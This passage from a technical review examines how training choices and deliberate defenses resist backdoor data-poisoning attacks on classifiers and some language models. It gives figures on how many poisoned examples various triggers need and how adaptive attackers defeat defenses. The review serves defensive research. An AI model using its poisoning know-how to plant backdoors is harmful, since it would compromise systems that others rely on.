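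| PATE | Unlimited (no noise) | 85.0% | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 2, labels only | 89.5% | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 0.9, labels only | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

ALIBI and DP-SGD were more accurate than PATE here. This may be partly because PATE's student model was trained only on the fifth of the data that had to be set aside as public images.

At ε = 2 and a base rate of 1%, the guarantee no longer limits the attack's success rate once three images are poisoned, but in practice the model in the DP-SGD row resisted 500. The theory does not ensure that it would resist 500 images designed with DP-SGD in mind.

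The label-only guarantee instead compares training on patched frog images labeled "bird" with training on the same images labeled "frog", and only the first teaches a backdoor. A clean-label attack changes no labels, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Razmi and colleagues chose their settings partly by measuring attack success, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. They also tested only one kind of trigger. The CIFAR-10 results might not hold for a whole network trained from scratch, where private training usually reduces accuracy more. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied differential privacy to backdoors in text classifiers in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*.

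### A guarantee from noisy augmentation

Data augmentation can also provide differential privacy if it includes enough random noise. *DP-InstaHide*, the method of Borgnia and colleagues, averages w training images with equal weights and adds Laplace noise (a type of random noise with occasional large values) to every pixel. If a run uses T such mixtures, they prove that the privacy budget is at most

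ε ≤ T / (ws)

where s is the scale of the noise. Mixing more images helps because each one contributes only 1/w of the result, so less noise can hide it. In this formula, averaging four images gives a limit on ε a quarter as large as adding the same noise to single images.

The guarantee is too weak to certify anything at the noise levels in their experiments. For mixtures of four images with a noise scale of 16/255 and a single pass through CIFAR-10, a tighter version of their formula gives an ε of about 210, and e^210 is useless as a limit even for one poisoned image. The true ε is far higher, because the proof assumes that the differences in pixel values between any two images add up to at most 1. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each and can differ by hundreds.

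Borgnia and colleagues report that the theory predicted the defense's success surprisingly well. It correctly predicted that wider mixtures and more noise would help, although the test used an attack that targets chosen images without a trigger. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing settings than for guaranteeing a level of protection.

### Certificates for training and test changes together

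A certificate proves that no attack within stated limits could have changed the model's answer for a particular input. The privacy guarantee above covers only changes to the training data, but a backdoor attacker also changes the test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both changes in one certificate.

The method trains many models with DP-SGD, each with fresh random noise, and also adds noise to the test image. It then outputs the answer that most models give. Differential privacy limits how far an attacker can shift the share of votes, so the attacker can't overturn a large enough majority. The method tracks the smallest possible δ for every value of ε, rather than a single pair of ε and δ. This avoids much of the slack in the e^(kε) calculation and lets the method combine training noise with test-time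 noise.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a pretrained ResNet-18, batches of 128 and a noise multiplier of 3. According to the paper, DP-SGD at these settings behaves much like simple Gaussian noise, so one can roughly estimate what a ten-epoch run can certify. The right-hand column applies when the change to the test image is as large as the standard deviation of the test noise.

| Share of models that agree | Training images the attacker may add or remove | The same, if the attacker also changes the test image |
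|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 10 | none |
| 90% | about 24 | about 15 |
| 99% | about 44 | about 39 |

Altering an existing image counts as two of these changes, one to remove the original and one to add the altered version. Even so, a few dozen changes is far better than the roughly four that the simple calculation allows at ε = 1, and more than the three images at the resistance point of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's easiest trigger.

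The limit on trigger size is much tighter. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, the certificate covers changes to the test image within an L2 limit of 0.2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that allows one pixel to change by a fifth of the range, or nine pixels by about 7% each. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1, five times the limit, so an ordinary patch trigger is well outside the certificate.

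A certificate that covers only changes to the training data can still help against a larger trigger. If it holds for an image of a frog with a patch added, a model trained on clean data would have given that image the same label, so the poisoned data can't have changed the label, whatever the size of the patch.

The paper also certifies an approach that needs no noise in training. It divides the data into, say, 100 parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. One changed example can alter at most one vote. If 90 models vote "frog" and ten vote "bird", the attacker needs at least 40 changes to create a tie. But each model learns from only 500 CIFAR-10 images, which lowers accuracy.

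Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the vote is correct and the certificate holds, so it falls as the permitted number of changes rises. Establishing it also requires many trained models. To show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of DP-SGD models would agree on an image, an engineer would need almost 700 models, all giving the same answer. The same models can be used for every test image, but few engineers could train that many large networks.

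The paper also corrects an earlier certificate for DP-SGD. Its proof assumed that changing many examples could shift the summed gradient no more than changing one could, so the earlier results overstated the protection.

### The cost to rare groups

Private training treats a poisoned example the same way as an unusual but legitimate one, so a guarantee that keeps a model from learning a trigger from a few examples also keeps it from learning anything else from so few. Suppose a model trained without any photographs of a rare frog species recognizes it 1% of the time. With ε = 1, adding three photographs can raise this to about 20% at most. The same calculation applies to three poisoned images.

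DP-SGD's noise has a similar effect on somewhat larger groups. In the ten-epoch run described earlier, 20 images can together push the weights about as far as one standard deviation of the noise, and a full class of 5,000 images can push them 250 times as far. So the noise barely obscures what the network learns about frogs in general, but it can hide what the network learns about an uncommon kind of frog. Clipping adds to the problem because it shrinks large gradients, which tend to come from images the network still gets wrong, and those are often the unusual ones.

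As with shorter training, average accuracy can hide this loss. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and the model's accuracy on it falls by 40 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Razmi and colleagues report accuracy for the whole test set, which has ten classes of similar size, so the modest accuracy loss from DP-SGD in their table could be much larger for some kinds of image. An engineer who wants to use private training against backdoors should measure accuracy separately for the smallest groups that matter.

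## Can ordinary hyperparameter tuning find a resistant configuration, and what does it cost?

Engineers already run automated searches for good hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. When researchers made backdoor resistance a second goal of that search, attackers needed roughly two and a half to five times as many poisoned examples, and clean accuracy fell by one to four percentage points. Larger gains in resistance quickly reduced accuracy further. Most of this evidence comes from one 2023 study of image classifiers and one small text task.

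### The search procedure

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their method Mithridates, after an ancient king who was rumored to take small doses of poison to build up immunity. The engineer poisons a copy of the training data during the search, then trains the final model on the original data. The method changes only settings, so it also suits commercial training services that don't let customers modify the training code. It has four steps:

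1. Search for settings that give high clean accuracy, with no added poison. An engineer who already has good settings can skip this step.
2. Measure the resistance point of those settings with an easy artificial trigger.
3. Poison the data at twice that rate and search again, this time for settings that combine high clean accuracy with low attack success.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

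The artificial trigger is a random pattern that overwrites a continuous run of values covering 5% of the input, so the same code works for images and text. In a CIFAR-10 image, 5% is about 154 of the 3,072 color values, which can form a band about five rows tall in a single color channel.

With too little poison in step 3, the model would not learn the trigger under any reasonable settings and the search would have nothing to improve, while with too much, only settings that badly damage accuracy would prevent the model from learning it. The first measurement on CIFAR-10 gave a resistance point of 3 images, so the second search used 6.

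The procedure takes a lot of computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models in the first search, 360 in the second and 27 to trace how attack success rises with the poisoning rate. The total, 486, is about five times as many models as an ordinary search the size of the first would require. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they saved time by stopping unpromising runs early.

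### Putting a price on accuracy

Some search tools can pursue two goals at once. They return a Pareto frontier, which is the set of configurations where neither measure can improve without the other getting worse, and the engineer picks one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a tool of this kind. For tools that can maximize only one number, they suggest

α · (clean accuracy) − (1 − α) · (attack success)

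where α sets how much accuracy counts. An engineer chooses it by deciding how large a loss of accuracy would be acceptable in return for how large a fall in attack success:

α = (fall in attack success) / (loss of accuracy + fall in attack success)

Suppose the engineer would give up 3 points of accuracy to reduce attack success from 100% to zero. Then α = 100/103, or about 0.971. The accuracy loss lowers the score by 0.971 × 3 = 2.91, and the fall in attack success raises it by 0.0291 × 100 = 2.91, so the score stays the same.

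This α gives one point of accuracy the same weight as about 33 points of attack success, and it does not guarantee that the search will give up the full 3 points of accuracy. On ImageNet, for example, the second search reduced the trigger's success from 70% to 25%. With this weighting, that 45-point reduction justifies losing only 1.35 points of accuracy. An engineer who would accept a 3-point loss for the same reduction would need to set α to 45/48, or about 0.94.

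### Results on five datasets

The table shows the resistance points before and after the second search. In CelebA-Smile, the model predicts whether a celebrity is smiling, and in RTE, it predicts whether one short text follows from another. Each count is the percentage multiplied by the size of that task's training set.

| Dataset | Training examples | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Increase | Poisoned examples |
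|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% | 0.120% | 3.4× | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA-Smile | 162,770 | 0.031% | 0.121% | 3.9× | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% | 0.032% | 5.3× | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | 0.010% | 2.5× | 51 → 128 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 0.402% | 1.566% | 3.9× | 10 → 39 |

Clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5% on CIFAR-10, from 92.7% to 90.5% on FashionMNIST and from 70.2% to 68.9% on RTE. On CIFAR-10, this means about a quarter more mistakes (13.5% of images instead of 10.7%). The RTE loss is too small to interpret, because it amounts to about two examples in a test set of about 166.

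One passage in the paper gives the starting point for FashionMNIST as 0.27% instead of 0.035%. The lower figure is probably right, since it appears in two tables and matches the reported 3.4-fold increase.

Measured by poisoning rate, the more complex image tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are easier to poison than the simple ones, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude. The number of poisoned examples doesn't follow the same pattern. Before tuning, ImageNet has the lowest rate of the five tasks but the highest count, at 51 images, almost the same as the 50 for CelebA-Smile. RTE has by far the highest rate and the second-lowest count. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the counts better indicate how much work an attacker has to do.

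The increases are also less precise than they look. The tested poisoning rates rose exponentially from 0.001% to 1%. If each of the 27 models used a different rate, neighboring rates would differ by about 30%, so the difference between a 3.4-fold and a 3.9-fold increase could come from a single step between tested rates.

### Do the new settings stop other triggers?

The search uses only the artificial trigger, so its results would have little value if they didn't carry over to triggers that a real attacker might choose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested four on CIFAR-10, strengthening published attacks so that they would need less poison:

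- **Single pixel:** one altered pixel in the top right corner.
- **Clean label:** a faint pattern added only to images that already belong to the target class, based on an attack called Narcissus.
- **Composite:** a pattern that changes size and position, like a physical object seen from different places.
- **Mixed labels:** one trigger with two outputs, depending on whether the image's true class is in the first or second half of the list.

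| Trigger | Resistance point | Increase | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 0.194% → 0.588% | 3.0× | 97 → 294 | 89.6% → 87.1% |
| Clean label | 0.018% → 0.066% | 3.7× | 9 → 33 | 89.8% → 86.3% |
| Composite | 0.256% → 0.776% | 3.0× | 128 → 388 | 89.2% → 86.1% |
| Mixed labels | 0.053% → 0.143% | 2.7× | 27 → 72 | 89.3% → 86.0% |

The protection carried over in all four tests, although the increases were smaller than the 5.3-fold increase for the artificial trigger. That trigger remained the easiest to learn after tuning, as the method requires. The results are encouraging, but all four tests used the same dataset.

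### The price of more resistance

An engineer can aim for more resistance by using more poisoned data in the second hyperparameter search. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this on CIFAR-10 and measured the resistance points for both the artificial trigger and the single-pixel trigger.

| Clean accuracy | Loss in points | Artificial trigger, poisoned images | Single pixel, poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
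| 89.3% | – | 3 | 95 |
| 87.2% | 2.1 | 8 (2.5×) | 290 (3.0×) |
| 74.5% | 14.8 | 28 (9.3×) | 890 (9.4×) |
| 46.9% | 42.4 | 312 (104×) | 4,705 (49.5×) |

The main CIFAR-10 result, 16 images for a loss of 2.8 points, falls between the second and third rows. Raising the resistance point from 16 images to 28 led to a further loss of 12 points, so the loss grows sharply somewhere beyond a fivefold increase. The configuration in the last row misclassifies more than half of ordinary images, and an attacker with the artificial trigger still needs to poison only 0.6% of the data.

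Other training methods may resist backdoors with less loss of accuracy. In the test by Razmi and colleagues described earlier, differentially private training prevented the network from learning a patch trigger from 500 poisoned images and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. But they trained only the last layers of a pretrained network, which makes it easier to preserve accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 classifier in the Mithridates experiments was trained from scratch.

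Letting the search alter the network itself may also help. In a small example on FashionMNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let it change the activation function, the dropout rate and the shape of the layers. The resistance point rose from 0.028% to 0.192% (17 to 115 images), while accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Because the search varied everything together, we can't tell whether dropout contributed.

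### What 16 images mean to an attacker

Needing 16 poisoned images instead of 3 makes no difference to an attacker who can upload a hundred to a site that the engineer scrapes. The increase matters when each poisoned image takes money or effort to place. Suppose a website accepts two photographs per account. The attacker then needs two accounts for the artificial trigger before tuning and eight after, and 64 accounts for the composite trigger before tuning and 194 after. An attacker could still create 194 accounts, but moderators would be more likely to notice. Tuning therefore works best alongside limits on how much data any one source can contribute, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also recommend.

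Published attacks usually use far more poison than this. Of the 15 that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list, 14 used poisoning rates between 0.1% and 50%, or 50 to 25,000 images on CIFAR-10. Many of them could probably have succeeded with less, so the list doesn't show how many would succeed against the tuned settings. The exception is Narcissus, at 0.05%, or 25 images. Tuning raised the resistance point of the strengthened version from 9 images to 33, so it could hinder an attacker with 25.

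The resistance point may also be too lenient a standard. At that point, attack success has already made roughly half of its full rise, yet Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count an attack as successful even if it works only occasionally, because occasional failures are dangerous in a self-driving car. An attacker satisfied with 10% or 20% success needs fewer than 16 images, though perhaps not many fewer, since the curve is steep.

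Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest reusing the resistance point in later training runs to save computation, but an old result may not apply to a larger dataset. If the dataset grew tenfold, 0.032% would be 160 images, though the attacker might still need only about 16. Measuring again after a large change in the data would be safer.

### Which settings mattered

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a statistical method called fANOVA to estimate how much each setting, by itself, explained the variation among models in the second CIFAR-10 search. A score of 0.36 means the setting accounted for 36% of the variation.

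| Setting | Importance for clean accuracy | Importance for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (SGD, Adam or Adadelta) | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Label noise | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Batch size | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient noise | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Momentum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate schedule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

No single setting had much influence on resistance. The scores in that column add up to only 0.37, so most of the variation comes from combinations of settings. This favors an automated search, because an engineer who adjusted one setting at a time could easily miss a combination that works. For the same reason, the scores can't be turned into simple advice such as "use more momentum", and they also don't show whether a higher value helps or hurts.

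Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov emphasize that different settings matter for accuracy and for resistance, which would explain how a search can improve one without losing much of the other. The optimizer's scores support this, but label noise ranks second for both. The optimizer's high score for accuracy may come partly from the very wide range of learning rates searched, from 0.00001 to 2. A rate that works for SGD can stop Adam from learning anything, so changing the optimizer could turn a good classifier into a useless one. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the smaller scores probably mean little.

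### The loss to a rare class

A model that resists learning from a few poisoned images may also learn poorly from a small class of legitimate ones. To test this, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and searched again for resistant settings. Accuracy on cats fell, but they show the size of the drop only in a graph.

Five hundred cats are about 1% of the reduced training set and about 30 times the number of poisoned images in the main result (16). The settings that keep out the poison therefore also harm much larger groups. This makes sense because a fixed pattern looks the same every time, so it takes fewer examples to learn than cats, which vary a great deal.

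As with private training, overall accuracy can hide much of this loss if the class is also rare in the test set, so the joint score would barely change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as a third goal. A fairness goal works only for groups that the engineer has thought of and can label. Adding more photographs of cats would help more directly, if they are available.

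### Are larger triggers pointless?

The method treats the artificial trigger as a worst case, although models learn larger triggers from even less poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker who can use a larger trigger doesn't need a backdoor. Adversarial patches, which are patterns optimized to fool a model at test time, typically cover 2% to 10% of an image and work without any poisoning. Changing 3% to 5% of an input can also be enough to change its meaning to a person.

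This argument works best for an attacker who can design a patch using a copy of the model or data similar to its training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that such attacks need this kind of access and don't let the attacker choose the pattern freely. Someone who can only upload images to a public website might still prefer a large trigger they can choose in advance, such as a particular T-shirt. Coverage is also a poor measure of how noticeable a trigger is, because a faint blended picture or a pattern of stripes covers the entire image but can be harder to see than a small patch.

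The 5% pattern may not be the worst case for its size either, because both the pattern and the images that carry it are random. An attacker could optimize the pattern or choose the images carefully. For language models, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies how to select sets of poisoned examples that make backdoor attacks stronger. On CIFAR-10, 3 images were enough before tuning, so a better attack could hardly have needed fewer. After tuning, a better attack could need fewer than 16 images, and the engineer's measurement would not reveal this.

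### Attackers who train with other settings

Lachnit and Karame object that Mithridates assumes an attacker who uses the same hyperparameters as everyone else and can't adjust them in response. This objection matters in federated learning, where malicious devices do their own training. It matters little when one engineer trains the model on collected data, because an attacker who only supplies data has no training settings to choose.

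Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also applied their method to federated learning, with CIFAR-10 divided among 100 users. The number of compromised users needed for a working backdoor rose from 4 to 9, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%. They assumed that attackers could change the data on their devices but not the training program. An attacker who could also change the program might need fewer than nine compromised users, because they could choose a different learning rate or train for longer.

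### Tuning language models

RTE, the only language task in the Mithridates experiments, is tiny, with 2,490 examples. Training hundreds of versions of a large language model from scratch would be far too expensive, but fine-tuning hundreds of small add-ons such as LoRA adapters can be affordable. There is also reason to expect a useful gain, because the lower learning rate that Souly and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the amount of poison needed 4.5 times, nearly as large an increase as Mithridates achieved on CIFAR-10. A joint search would also have to measure any loss of ordinary performance, which Souly and colleagues did not do.

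Two 2026 papers use related searches to tune deliberate defenses for language models. *TamperBench* (2026) tests whether a model's safety training survives fine-tuning by an attacker. It first searches for effective attack settings on an undefended model, then runs 30 trials to find defense settings that make the model's answers less harmful after the attack. Tuning the attack makes this a stricter test than using a fixed artificial trigger. But the attacker controls the fine-tuning, so the results don't show which settings would protect an engineer who fine-tunes on doubtful data.

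*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a defense that adds its own poisoned examples to the training data. The researchers chose how many to add by comparing rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% on Llama-2-7B, looking for low attack success with little loss of clean accuracy. They also varied the attacker's poisoning rate on Qwen3-8B, using a backdoor that produces toxic text. Most of the four triggers they tested worked poorly at 10%, but three worked more than 60% of the time at 20%. The artificial trigger needed only 1.566% on RTE after tuning, so an engineer who measured resistance only with triggers like these four could greatly overestimate how much poison an easier one would need.

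## Does incidental resistance hold against an attacker who expects it?

Incidental resistance usually doesn't hold against an attacker who expects it. An attacker who knows the training settings can often get around them by poisoning more examples or by picking a trigger that the settings don't disturb. In one test of DP-SGD, using about four times as much poison raised attack success from 4% to 99%. Deliberate defenses can withstand far more poison for a similar loss of accuracy, but they take extra work and have their own weaknesses.

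### What a defense has to show

A training choice should count as a defense only if the evidence for it includes four things:

- **A threat model.** This states what the attacker controls (a few uploaded images, a tenth of the data or the training program itself) and what they know about the settings.
- **Several kinds of trigger.** A method that stops a corner patch may do nothing against a faint pattern over the whole image, or against poisoned images with correct labels.
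- **An adaptive attacker.** An attacker who knows the settings can train a copy of the model and keep whichever attack works best.
- **A fair measure of cost.** The right comparison is a model trained well on clean data. A poisoned or undertrained baseline can make a costly method look free.

Most research on deliberate defenses also falls short of this standard. In a 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers proposing backdoor defenses. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The papers almost never included an adaptive attacker or reported computing time, and they rarely considered clean-label attacks. When the reviewers reran selected defenses on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defenses did substantially worse than originally reported.

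### Attacks that adapt to augmentation and noise

In their 2020 paper, Borgnia and colleagues ran the Witches' Brew attack with and without adaptation. The attack changes 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, by at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, so that the trained network misclassifies one particular test image. It is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger. The attacker picks changes that make training on the changed images move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label.

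The attacker needs a stand-in for the victim's network to work out that direction. The adaptive attacker trains the stand-in with the same augmentation as the victim. Against DP-SGD, the attacker approximates the effect of the noisy gradients.

| Training method | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
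| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| DP-SGD, weak noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, strong noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each image, here four with different squares blanked out, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. It resisted the adaptive attacker best but lowered clean accuracy by six percentage points, although the paper describes the augmentations as causing almost no loss of accuracy.

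Borgnia and colleagues report 20 runs for each percentage. Each run tests one image, so 20 runs should produce only multiples of 5%, and percentages such as 1% and 72% must come from some other count. The samples are small either way. With 20 runs, the drop under CutMix is from 15 successes to 12 and the rise under MaxUp is from one to four, so chance could explain both. The increases for strong DP-SGD noise and four-image mixup are too large to be explained by chance.

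Borgnia and colleagues suggest that an attacker can't easily adapt to CutMix because they can't predict where the pasted box will fall, while mixup always leaves the whole altered image visible. This would explain why adapting doesn't help against CutMix, but not why adapting would weaken the attack.

These percentages don't carry over to backdoors, because Witches' Brew depends on predicting the victim's gradients, while a patch attack needs only a patch that survives training, such as Turner and colleagues' four-corner version. The experiment does show that a test against an attacker who doesn't adapt can be misleading. In the basic test, strong DP-SGD noise looked like the best protection and mixup looked better than CutMix, but neither ranking held once the attacker adapted.

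### More poison or a stronger trigger

An attacker's simplest response to a resistant configuration is to poison more examples. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, compared DP-SGD with their own defense. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack with two amounts of poison.

| Noise level | Attack success, 300 poisoned images | Attack success, 1,250 poisoned images | Clean accuracy, 1,250 poisoned images |
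|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 88.8% | 98.0% | 89.4% |
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 99.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 80.3% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 69.0% | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 8.0% | 44.3% |

The 0.05 setting gives no protection against 1,250 poisoned images, even though it would appear to work in a test with 300. Adding enough noise to stop the larger attack makes the classifier wrong more than half the time. Razmi and colleagues got much better results from DP-SGD, but they trained only the last layers of a pretrained network.

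More poison should also overcome other settings that raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, such as a lower learning rate or the tuned configurations of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. These settings raise the number severalfold at most, and many attacks need few poisoned examples to begin with. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 worked almost every time with 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 250 images.

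When training resists a backdoor by damaging the trigger, as with augmentation or adversarial training, an attacker needs a different trigger rather than more copies of the same one.

A stronger trigger can help an attacker against a weight penalty, as long as it is stronger at test time. *BackdoorBench* varied the strength of a blended picture separately in training and testing. Once the training trigger was strong enough for the network to learn, strengthening it at test time generally made the attack work better. An attacker could therefore hide a faint pattern in the training images and use a bolder one later, if nobody inspects the inputs.

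Neither response does much to stop the network from forgetting the backdoor. If the engineer finishes with a long period of clean training, the attacker needs either a trigger that survives it or continued access to the training process, which adaptive attackers in federated learning may have.

### How two deliberate defenses work

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method of Li and colleagues, turns the speed of trigger learning against the attacker. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the usual loss ℓ on each example with

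sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

When the loss on an image falls below 0.5, or about 61% confidence in the label, the method flips the sign of the loss so that training pushes it back up. This keeps clean images near the threshold, but the trigger is so easy to learn that many poisoned images still fall well below it. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In a test with a patch on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, all of the images set aside were poisoned, compared with 26% when training used the ordinary loss.

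When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 suspects and retrained the network, the attack still worked every time, because 4,500 poisoned images remained. Their method keeps the suspects. After 60 epochs of ordinary training, it spends the last 20 epochs raising the loss on the suspects while lowering it on everything else. This breaks the link between the patch and the label, and it reduced attack success to 3%. Smoothing the suspects' labels or adding noise to their pixels left attack success at 100%.

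Decoupled training, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps the labels away from the network while it learns its features. It has three stages:

1. The network learns features from the images alone, by self-supervised learning. A frog with a patch ends up near other frogs because nothing ties it to birds.
2. The features stay fixed while a final layer learns from all the labels. The label "bird" on a patched frog now looks like a mistake, so its loss stays high. The method trusts the half of the images with the lowest loss.
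3. The whole network trains on the trusted images with their labels and on the other half without labels.

The first stage is essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary supervised training, the patch attack worked 100% of the time. The third stage mainly restores accuracy, which was only about 82% when they stopped after the second stage.

### What the defenses achieve and cost

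The table shows CIFAR-10 results from the two original papers. The figures for decoupled training and DP-SGD come from the same experiments, so they are directly comparable. Li and colleagues used a smaller network and more poison, so the baseline for their results is their own clean accuracy of 89.1% without poison. Huang and colleagues' undefended networks scored 94% to 95%.

| Trigger | Anti-Backdoor Learning: attack success / clean accuracy | Decoupled training: attack success / clean accuracy | DP-SGD: attack success / clean accuracy |
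|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.0% / 86.1% | 1.0% / 92.4% | 14.6% / 44.2% |
| Blended pattern | 16.2% / 84.1% | 1.7% / 92.2% | 20.7% / 53.1% |
| Patch on distorted, correctly labeled images | 0% / 89.0% | 0% / 89.7% | 8.0% / 44.3% |

DP-SGD did far worse even though Huang and colleagues tuned its noise level for each attack, using the measured attack success. They ran their own method with one default setting throughout.

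Across ten attacks, Li and colleagues' method averaged 84.8% clean accuracy, more than four points below the 89.1% of a model trained on clean data, although they report that it matches such a model. It nearly does on unpoisoned data, where it reaches 88.4%. Its average under attack is still above the 83.6% of the undefended networks, but these were trained on poisoned data without augmentation, so they are a weak baseline.

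Anti-Backdoor Learning added less than 10% to training time on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues estimate that their three stages take roughly 4, 0.6 and 2 times as much computation as standard training, or about 6.6 times in total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give a range of 3 to 12 times.

### How the defenses have held up

*BackdoorBench* tested both methods under the same conditions. Decoupled training generally let more attacks through as the poisoning rate rose, because its filter missed more poisoned images, but Anti-Backdoor Learning tended to fail at lower rates. When a clean-label attack poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, all 500 images the method set aside were poisoned. With 5% poisoned, none of the images it set aside were, so its last stage unlearned clean images.

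Low poisoning rates don't always defeat Anti-Backdoor Learning. In Li and colleagues' own tests with 1% poison, it reduced the success rate of a similar clean-label attack from 54% to zero. The threshold of 0.5 may partly explain the difference. Li and colleagues found that the exact value hardly mattered, but they checked this with only one attack. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes the threshold as sensitive to the attack.

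Other recent comparisons are also mixed. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that Anti-Backdoor Learning and four other defenses stopped a simple pattern and a frequency-based trigger at 5% poisoning. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, decoupled training and two other methods, and none resisted every attack.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* proposes a replacement called HARVEY, which trains a network to be as backdoored as possible. It starts with the half of the data that is easiest for a briefly trained network, trains a new network on those images, makes it unlearn the others and then divides the data again. After about ten rounds, the network recognizes the trigger and little else, so the images it still labels confidently are probably poisoned. That group also includes many real bird images, which HARVEY recovers using the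 network from the first round. Attack success stayed below 2% across six attacks. But five of them poisoned 10% of the data, and HARVEY could be less effective with much less poisoned data because it depends on learning the trigger well.

The evidence is weakest on adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned images above the threshold, but they leave the question to future work. Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who could alter the entire image to make poisoned images cluster together in the self-supervised features. The attack worked 99.7% of the time without a defense and 1.0% of the time with decoupled training. But the attacker optimized the trigger against one fixed network, and the features changed when the defender trained a new one.

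A more promising attack would target the self-supervised stage. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) planted a backdoor by pasting a patch onto unlabeled images from one category. Huang and colleagues set such attacks aside because, they say, the attacks require control over training, but this one only adds images to the dataset.

If the patched images are real birds with correct labels, the second stage adds little protection. In the clean-label test, a quarter of the target class was poisoned, and poisoned images made up only 33% to 43% of those the filter ranked as most suspicious in that class. The protection therefore came mostly from the features. They resisted the small patch in that test, but Tejankar and colleagues found that a larger patch could get into self-supervised features about a third of the time.

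### When incidental resistance is worth having

An engineer who can change the training code can get much more protection from a deliberate defense than from hyperparameter search, for a similar loss of accuracy. Decoupled training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2.5 points and stopped a patch on 2,500 images. Hyperparameter search lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and raised the resistance point from 3 images to 16. The networks and triggers differ, but not by enough to explain such a large gap.

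Relying on incidental resistance makes more sense when the engineer can only change training settings, or when a choice such as CutMix improves ordinary accuracy anyway. The resistance can also discourage an attacker who finds poisoned examples hard to add. It gives false confidence when they are easy to add, or when the evidence for it comes from one trigger at one poisoning rate.

The two kinds of protection could also complement each other. An attacker can overcome resistant settings by adding more poison, but that makes the attack easier for Anti-Backdoor Learning to find. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise present resistant settings as compatible with defenses that handle higher poisoning rates. No one appears to have directly tested how well the combination works.

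Combining augmentation with Anti-Backdoor Learning carelessly could backfire, because the method needs the network to learn the trigger quickly. Augmentation can slow that learning and make poisoned images harder to tell from clean ones. Li and colleagues therefore switch augmentation off while they look for suspect images and use it only in the 60 epochs that follow. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* also leaves it out while selecting data. An engineer who wants to use both should also leave augmentation off during the search, and should check that a low learning rate or heavy regularization isn't hiding the poisoned images.
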